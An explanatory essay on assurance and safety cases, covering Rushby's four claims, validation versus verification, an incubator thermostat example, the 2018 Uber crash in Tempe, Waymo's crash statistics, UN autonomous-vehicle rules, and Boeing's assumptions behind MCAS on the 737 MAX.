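# Assurance cases: the different evidence needed for validation and verification

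## What an assurance case is and the four claims it must support

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property. That property may be safety, security, reliability or protection of the environment. When it is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, defines a safety case as a documented set of evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" for the system being safe enough in one particular use and setting. For example, a valve that is safe in a water main may be dangerous in a chemical plant.

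Older safety laws prescribed specific remedies for specific dangers. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) recounts an accident at Hartley Colliery in England in 1862, when the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. The 204 miners below suffocated, and Britain then passed a law requiring at least two outlets for every seam in a mine. Such rules protect against dangers that have already killed people, but they do little when a new design fails in a new way.

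The British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. The idea spread after a committee under Lord Robens argued in a 1972 report to the British government that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Accidents then led to wider use. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Soon afterwards, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive requiring operators of hazardous sites to write safety reports. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, which adopted them, and within a decade its reportable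 accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%. Rushby, who gives this figure, does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after the disaster.

The next change came in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers on the British safety case found no good way to include computers in a narrative about the plant, so they decided to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence with the safety goals. For years authors wrote that argument in prose, where it was hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, complained in 1995 that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". During the 1990s authors began to lay the argument out as a hierarchy, often in a diagram.

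A long record of successful tests cannot replace the argument, at least where failure would be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show why for airliners in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Regulators expect that no failure severe enough to prevent safe flight and landing will occur in the operating life of all airplanes of one type, which works out to roughly one such failure in a billion flying hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, we can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without one. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. The confidence has to come largely from knowledge of how the system works and how it was built.

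### Claims, evidence and argument steps

A claim is a statement about the system, its surroundings or its development that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, measured or calculated, such as a test campaign, a review, a mathematical proof or years of operating history. An argument step gives the reason for believing a claim based on evidence or on more detailed claims, called subclaims. The steps form something like a tree, with the critical property at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

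Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, separates steps that rest on evidence from steps that rest on subclaims. For a step that rests on evidence, assessors decide whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the claim as settled. For a step that rests on subclaims, they check whether the subclaims together logically imply the claim above, and often they do not. In Rushby's example, showing that an airplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the airplane is safe, because safe parts can make a dangerous whole. Such a step needs a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. For example, engineers commonly split "the system is safe" into one subclaim for each hazard. The sideclaim is then that they have found all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination.

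The two common notations are Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Both draw the case as a network of nodes and arrows. GSN uses the terms goal, strategy and solution for a claim, an argument and an item of evidence, and adds symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Both notations also correspond closely to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides any argument into claims, the facts that ground them and the "warrants" that justify moving from the facts to the claims; Bishop and colleagues set out the correspondence. The main difference is that CAE emphasises the written justification for each step, which can be long, while GSN emphasises the structure of the whole case. GSN also lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals without a strategy.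 Rushby dislikes this because two readers may assume different reasons for the same connection.

### The four claims

Neither notation settles what a case has to establish. Rushby works this out from the relation between a system and the world around it. Assumptions are statements about that world, including the people and other equipment in it. Requirements are the effects that the system must have on the world, or must not have, with nothing about how it will bring them about. The specification describes what the system itself must do, and the implementation is the code and hardware that people put into use. Behind all of these stands the intent, which is what customers and the public want. The system will serve that intent if four claims are true:

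1. The requirements match the intent.
2. The assumptions match the world.
3. Given the assumptions, anything that meets the specification will also meet the requirements.
4. Given the assumptions, the implementation meets the specification.

Rushby counts a violation of any of the four claims as a fault, so a system is faulty if its specification is mistaken, even if the code implements that specification exactly.

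Customers often leave much of their intent unstated. Those who order banking software describe accounts and payments but assume, without saying so, that the software will not lose their data or expose it to strangers. Rushby wants developers to write down such expectations as critical requirements wherever violating them could cause serious harm. Most of these requirements are prohibitions, and they seldom have much to do with why people bought the system, so they are easy to neglect during design.

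Validation addresses the claims about intent and the world, while verification addresses those about specification and implementation. Engineers remember the difference with two questions, "are we building the right system?" for validation and "are we building the system right?" for verification. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits both questions, with "product" in place of "system", to a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Boehm had already written about the subject in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979).

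Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the claim about the specification a logical form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a paper of 1997. With A for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, it reads:

A, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right can be proved from what is on its left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains why S and R differ. A requirement is a condition on the environment, much of which is out of the machine's direct reach. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can use to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. The assumptions supply the other information about the environment needed to prove R. Looking back on the 1997 paper, Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

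Even if a proof of this formula is correct, the requirement may fail because an assumption is false. If two assumptions contradict each other, every requirement follows from them, even absurd ones, so a proof that comes too easily is a reason to check the assumptions for contradictions.

Standards and textbooks use all these words in conflicting ways. One established definition of validation is the evaluation of finished software against its written requirements, which Rushby mostly counts as verification. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", although it expresses a claim that Rushby assigns to verification. Aviation engineers often use "requirement" for a sentence about what equipment shall do. From here on, a requirement is an effect on the world, and a specification is a description of the system.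 Validation concerns the match with intent and with the world, and verification concerns the match between requirements, specification and implementation.

### Why the evidence differs in kind

Requirements are written in a document, but intent exists in people's minds and in the habits of institutions. Evidence that the two agree can only be a record of whom the developers asked, how they asked, and how they searched the answers for errors and omissions. A proof can show that two requirements contradict each other, but it cannot show that anybody wants either of them. The assumptions must also be checked against something outside the documents, the physical and social world, so the evidence for them is measurement, experiment and experience of use. An engineer may derive one assumption from others by the laws of physics, but the derivation must ultimately rest on some observation.

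The claims about specification and implementation relate one document to another. Engineers can write requirements, specifications and programs in languages with exact meanings, and a computer can then check a proof that one satisfies the next. This is formal verification. A proof can cover all the ways in which a program can run, whereas testing samples only some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, who helped to create one of the early methods of this kind at IBM's Vienna laboratory, on what such proofs leave out. Jones accepts that one can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, but calls the specification's usefulness "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

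A proof can leave doubt even about the claim it is meant to establish. Rushby insists on evidence for the "attendant doubts" of each claim as well as for the claim itself. An attendant doubt is a reason to distrust the evidence. For a proof, the usual ones are that the proof tool has a bug and that the formal text does not mean what its writers think. The second is hard to remove because plain language connects formal terms to the world. *Terminology*, a student guide to Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. A proof checker cannot establish whether a designation is apt. Hardware raises a similar difficulty, because a proof about a program is about its text, while the chip that runs the program is part of the physical world.

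In some industries, most of the rules cover claims that proof and testing can check. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, deals entirely with the claims about specification and implementation, and sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby reported in 2017 that no aircraft accident or serious incident had been traced to a flaw in software development. Some had involved flawed requirements, which Rushby prefers to call specifications, but aviation has separate guidelines for those. Software development's record is impressive, though Rushby adds that nobody has a good explanation of why the 71 objectives work.

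### A thermostat for an incubator

The thermostat of an Isolette, an incubator for premature infants, illustrates all four claims. Lempia and Miller (2009) use it as a teaching example in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The thermostat senses the air temperature, turns a heater on and off, and lets a nurse set the desired range. Most of what Lempia and Miller call requirements belong to the specification, as defined above. The actual requirement is that the air in the incubator stays within the nurse's range.

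The sketch below takes its scenario, assumptions and control rule from Lempia and Miller, who did not write an assurance case for the device. A developer would have to supply the nurses' review, the trials, the proof and the tests.

- Top claim: the thermostat keeps the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature.
  - The requirement matches the intent: air within the nurse's range is what the infant needs.
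    - Evidence: nurses' review of a step-by-step scenario of use.
    - Attendant doubt: the scenario may leave out situations that matter.
  - The assumptions match the world: the air in a shut incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F a minute.
    - Evidence: temperature logs from heating and cooling trials.
    - Attendant doubt: the trials may not resemble a hospital ward.
  - The specification meets the requirement: the control rule keeps the air within range.
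    - Evidence: a proof from the rule and the assumptions.
    - Attendant doubt: "current temperature" in the proof may not be that of the air around the infant.
  - The implementation meets the specification: the software and electronics follow the rule.
    - Evidence: tests at and around each end of the range.
    - Attendant doubt: the units in hospitals may run a different version of the software.

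In the scenario, a nurse turns the incubator on, sets the temperature range, waits for the air to reach it, places the infant inside, checks the temperature on rounds, and then removes the infant and turns everything off. Writing out these steps helps find omissions. While the air warms, the nurse needs a display of the current temperature and a status display that shows when the thermostat is ready. But the scenario covers only normal operation. Lempia and Miller's first list of goals contains only the infant's comfort and a low manufacturing cost, and a warning to the nurse when the infant becomes too hot or too cold appears only in the completed version.

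Another gap is that the intent concerns the infant, while the requirement concerns the air. Lempia and Miller connect the two by giving clinical reasons for the permitted settings. Below 97°F, an infant may lose too much heat and suffer a drop in heart rate. Above 100°F, doctors may mistake the infant's warmth for a fever and order a blood culture and a lumbar puncture. A clinician is needed to judge whether these reasons are good.

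The design also needs the assumption about the rate of warming, because the thermostat might not turn the heater off in time if the air could warm faster than 1°F a minute. That reason isn't evidence that the assumption is true. To get evidence, someone has to put sensors in real incubators. The assumption also holds only while the incubator is "properly shut", and people on a ward open doors. Another assumption, that the nurse's range always lies between 97°F and 100°F, can be true at first and become false without any change to the thermostat. Lempia and Miller point out that a dial can be built so that it physically enforces these limits. If the manufacturer replaces the dial with a keypad, a nurse may be able to type 110.

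The control rule turns the heater on when the air is below the range and off when it is above. Within the range it leaves the heater as it was, so a warming incubator keeps warming until it reaches the upper limit. Suppose the electronics act within six seconds of a reading that calls for a change. At 1°F a minute, the air can move 0.1°F in that time. Lempia and Miller allow the sensor an error of 0.1°F, so the air can overshoot either limit by as much as 0.2°F. The requirement as stated therefore does not hold, because the rule leaves the heater on until the air has reached the upper limit. The developer must write a tolerance into the requirement or make the rule act earlier.

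Attempting the proof also reveals missing assumptions. An upper limit on the rate of warming does not guarantee that the air warms at all when the heater is on, and in a cold enough room it might not. The proof also needs the assumption that the air stops warming once the heater is off, which a hot heating element could prevent. The proof cannot detect a sensor in the wrong place. Lempia and Miller define the current temperature as that of the air inside the incubator, and the proof still succeeds if the air beside the heater is warmer than the air beside the infant.

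Tests of the implementation should include readings just below, at and just above each limit, with the heater initially on in some runs and off in others, because within the range the correct output depends on whether the heater was already on. A developer answers the doubt about versions by adding as evidence a record of which software the testers used and which the factory installed. A case grows as developers answer each defeater (a specific reason why a claim or a step might be wrong).

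### From a measured claim to a useful claim

Passing those tests does not show that the thermostat follows its rule at every temperature. For this reason, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the use of evidence into two steps. The measured claim states what the evidence is, for example that a set of tests reached a certain coverage of the code. The useful claim states what the evidence means, for example that the code has no unreachable parts. A justification must connect the two claims, and it is often a piece of theory with a case of its own.

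The longer paper's example comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour so that more of its airplanes would survive. Damaged planes back from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. The measured claim is that, of these three parts, the fuselage had the most holes per square foot. This does not support the useful claim that the fuselage needs the armour, because, as Abraham Wald noticed, all the figures came from planes that had returned. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the sample because they had crashed, so Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

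A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence gives the same answer. It goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

A positive value means the evidence supports the claim, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. Let C be the claim that hits to the fuselage are the deadliest, and E the finding that returning planes have most of their holes there. If C were true, most planes with many such hits would not have come back, so E would be improbable. E is much more probable if C is false. The logarithm is therefore negative, and the bullet holes are evidence against C, although they first seemed to support it.

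Wald's inference needs the sideclaim that enemy fire hit each square foot of an airplane about equally often. If gunners rarely hit the engines, a low count of holes there would not be evidence that engine hits were fatal. The holes in returning planes cannot establish the sideclaim, so it needs other evidence, such as a study of how the enemy aimed.

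## Driverless cars: showing that the requirements are the right ones

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but software had been steering and braking for the previous 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

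| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
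| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it never detected that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It gave no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only after classifying them as a pedestrian continuously for long enough to track their speed, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

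With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the design's limit. In such cases the design delayed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber's engineers had feared that, without the delay, false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash. In that situation the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, not hard braking to reduce the force of the impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

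The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and in the last second it did what its design prescribed. Even if Uber had proved that the code matched the design in every detail, the car would still have discarded the woman's past positions and held back the brakes. The public surely intends cars to avoid people wherever they cross. Either Uber's written requirements covered only people at crosswalks and did not match that intent, or they covered everyone and the specification did not meet them. In both cases, nobody could have found the fault by comparing the code with the specification.

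A better classifier might have saved the woman, but the NTSB expects an experimental system to make recognition errors and holds its developer responsible for guarding against them. Uber had switched off one available guard, the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, whose radar worked on the same frequencies as Uber's. The missing situation, people crossing mid-block, was also familiar. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered it, and their training covered it.

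### Searching for what the requirements leave out

Developers usually begin the search for omissions with a hazard analysis. Engineers take each function of the car and ask what harm would follow if it acted too late, not at all, or when it should not. For example, the car behind may hit the test car if the emergency brakes come on needlessly, and a pedestrian may die if they fail to come on. Uber's one-second delay reduced needless braking but made the car brake too late, and its engineers would have had to justify that trade-off in a written analysis. The analysis gives a reason for each requirement, but it covers only the harms that the analysts think of.

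ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, directs this analysis at malfunctions, but nothing had malfunctioned in Tempe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the dangers that remain when everything works as built, because the car perceives too little, decides badly or has a poor specification. ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet by whether they make it behave dangerously and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with a known dangerous situation by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. To find unknown ones, they drive long distances, vary simulated traffic at random, and study accidents and near misses. They then write a requirement and a test for each one they find. Uber already knew that people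 cross mid-block, and had prepared its operators for this but not its software.

Developers also have to decide when they have searched enough. Good and Turing found a way to estimate how much remains undiscovered. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose engineers log 2,000 events in which the car behaved unexpectedly, and 40 kinds of event occurred only once. The next such event then has about a 2% chance of being of a kind they have never seen. The estimate depends on how the engineers sort events into kinds, assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and doesn't measure how deadly the new events will be.

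Scenario catalogues record known situations so that engineers can rerun them, with a road layout, other road users, and ranges for their speeds and timing. Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash works like a small catalogue. Volvo simulated a standard car with its factory braking switched on and varied the woman's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This is good evidence about one kind of crossing if, as Volvo assumed, the sensors work perfectly and the pedestrian walks in a straight line at a constant speed.

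Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, similarly tested its software on simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But records of human crashes don't include those that only a computer would cause. For example, software could discard a pedestrian's earlier positions because it now classifies her as a bicycle.

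UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is aimed at omissions in the safety case. It contains long lists of prompts, topics that the author of a case should either address or explain why they do not apply, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. A prompt about road users who break traffic rules, for example, would lead a developer to describe how the car handles people crossing mid-block, or to admit in writing that it does not. An independent assessor then judges the answers. Like the law passed after the Hartley Colliery disaster, the prompts draw on earlier failures, but they leave the remedy to the developer. They cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of, and a developer can answer every one of them with weak evidence.

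Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the British developer Wayve, organise the search as a grid. They divide a car's life into three phases (requirements engineering, verification and validation, and use on the road) and examine each under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. An empty cell is easy to spot, but a full grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entries in a cell may be incomplete, and Chen and colleagues accept that the range of driving conditions is too large to test exhaustively.

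### How many miles without a death

Public roads produce situations that nobody thought to put in a catalogue. The difficulty with road data is that deaths are rare. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

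r ≈ 3/n

The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To bring the bound down to that rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles, without a fatal crash. Some crashes kill more than one person, so fatal crashes are a little rarer than deaths and the distance needed is a little longer. The distance also grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise it to 303 million miles.

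This test is hard to pass. A fleet as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times safer would fail about one time in four. A single fatal crash raises the upper bound on the death rate to about 4.7/n and the distance required to about 430 million miles. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop there about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Those trips gave almost no evidence about the risk of killing someone, because the bound for that distance is nearly 500 times the national death rate of 2025.

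The formula also assumes that r stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Miles driven on an old release are direct evidence only about that release. Waymo had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June, so it was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would need some 16 months to drive 273 million miles on one unchanged release, during which it could not fix any faults it found.

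A developer who wants to count the old miles towards a new release needs a sideclaim that the new release is at least as safe as the ones before it. Rerunning a scenario catalogue supports that sideclaim for the situations it covers. For other situations, the developer has to argue from what changed in the software, and it is hard to tell which behaviour a change to a large neural network has affected. Engineers can reduce the miles they need by combining them with other grounds for confidence, as nuclear engineers do for reactor protection systems, but a new release may weaken those grounds too.

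### How Waymo and Aurora argue their cases

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers mainly on injuries, which are common enough to count. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car. It recorded 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had found a similar reduction for pedestrians, 92%, in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

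Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing San Francisco robotaxis with a national average would give a very different result.

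Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crash in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the 3/n upper bound on their crash rate is 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. They had none in Atlanta either, but over only 8.6 million miles, which gives a bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for both cities, but only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers.

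Some differences between the two groups remain. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. None of its cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz pointed out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, used insurance claims over 25 million miles to examine the effect of old cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. There is no equivalent study for drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

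Waymo makes no statistical claim about deaths. It counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and explains that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 273 million calculated above, but that figure applies only if there have been no fatal crashes, which Waymo does not claim.

Waymo presents a safety case, rather than these statistics, as its reason for releasing a car. The statistics pool the miles of all its releases, which is sensible for measuring how its service has affected safety on the streets but does not show that the next release is safe. The safety case's top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The case divides the possible hazards among the vehicle's construction, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, and sets criteria that each new release must meet. Waymo then uses the crash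 data to check whether this process has been approving safe releases. This check is useful but late, because people would have to be injured before it could detect a dangerous release.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021 as a hierarchy of goals. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Under it, Aurora claims that the vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation, stays safe when something fails, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. It also claims that the company keeps finding and correcting safety problems, and that the company is trustworthy. The Tempe investigation suggests that these claims about the company matter for safety. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no corporate safety plan and rarely checked on its operators, although it had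 cameras in the cars. Aurora's published framework omits most of the evidence for its claims. Outsiders can therefore check whether Aurora is making the right claims, but have to trust the company or its auditors on whether the claims are true.

### What the law requires of a safety case

Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission when Uber was testing in Tempe, and federal safety reports were voluntary. The United Nations has since written rules that make a safety case central to approval. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

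The rules come in two versions. The first, a UN Regulation, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is also meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It is not binding in a country until that country writes it into national law.

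*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, describes what the draft technical regulation requires. The manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also define the roads, weather and traffic the system is designed for, run an audited safety management system, and report safety-related events once the cars are on the road. Authorities may ask for more tests and examine whether the simulations are credible. UN News (2026) lists the credibility of simulations among manufacturers' main duties. The draft contains general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical limit on crashes.

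National laws differ. The European Union already has detailed rules for automated driving and approves vehicles before sale. China's delegate said at the meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the country is preparing a national regulation based on the UN text but with more detailed provisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that hold these vehicles at least to the level of careful and competent human drivers. The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems when Sidley wrote in March 2026, and the firm thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the requirement to be "free from unreasonable risk" is neither.

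### Who decides what is safe enough

One objection to trying to show that a driverless car's requirements are the right ones is that evidence can show how often the car injures people, but not how many injuries are acceptable. Two people may agree that a fleet kills half as many people per mile as human drivers do and still disagree about whether to allow it, and more data will not settle that disagreement. One wants the fleet on every road immediately, while the other thinks that no company should sell a car with a fault that it knows will kill someone.

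Waymo concedes part of this, saying that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It leaves that judgement to the criteria in its safety case, but it chose those criteria itself. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Because the model counts only total harm, it answers the argument that cars should be perfect before release in order to save lives, but not concerns about who gets hurt or the view that a company should meet a stricter standard than a tired driver.

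Regulators respond by setting a standard and requiring manufacturers to explain how they meet it. Under the UN Regulation, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That driver is an ideal, so there are no crash statistics for one. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on this point (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied the level of such a driver, taking account of national differences. It could model the driver's reactions or describe the driver's expected behaviour. The proposal would let others challenge the manufacturer's choice, but two manufacturers could still choose differently.

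The choice of standard matters less when a car's crash rate is far from the threshold. As a rough test with invented figures, suppose drunk and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles and have half of all injury crashes. The remaining drivers would then have injury crashes at about 56% of the average rate, or 2.1 per million miles in Waymo's cities. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about two-thirds lower. People who disagree about the proper standard could therefore still agree that Waymo meets it for injuries in the places where it drives. The data do not yet allow such a conclusion about deaths, and the choice of standard could decide the result for a company with fewer miles or a smaller advantage.

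The threshold is a social choice, as the objection says, but a safety case can still include evidence about that choice. It can record who set the threshold, whom they consulted, and whether the figures for pedestrians and cyclists meet it separately, since the average can improve while one group becomes less safe. Pedestrians bear much of the risk but, unlike passengers, don't agree to it by choosing to ride. In Tempe, Uber decided for itself how much risk to impose on them, and Arizona had no procedure for reviewing that decision before the tests began.

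## The Boeing 737 MAX: showing that assumptions about the world are true

Boeing wrongly assumed that if one of the 737 MAX's automatic functions moved part of the tail when it should not, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two airplanes crashed within five months of each other after the function did this, and 346 people died.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is a more fuel-efficient version of an older 737, with larger engines that Boeing mounted further forward and higher on the wings. The NTSB, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics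 Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and only when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with trim switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

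Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and limited its movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Test pilots then found that the airplane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine, leaving a crew that did not interrupt it with about four times as much movement to reverse.

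### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS stopped while the crew had the flaps extended again, then resumed when they retracted them. Over the next six minutes, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew trimmed it back up. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

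On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. After MCAS had moved the stabilizer twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and then apparently used them. The airplane was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows the electric trim working again, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS moved the stabilizer once more and the airplane dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

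### The safety argument

Boeing's argument that an unintended activation was tolerable had roughly five steps:

1. MCAS might move the stabilizer nose-down to its limit when it should not. This is the hazard.
2. The crew will notice, because the trim wheel beside them turns, the flight path changes or the column becomes heavier. This is an assumption about people and needs validation.
3. The crew will trim the nose back up at once and, if the movement continues, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. This also needs validation.
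4. If they do so, they can return to level flight without exceptional skill or strength, so the hazard is no worse than "major". This is verification, because it works out what follows from the assumptions.
5. The systems that support MCAS are reliable enough for a major hazard. This is verification too.

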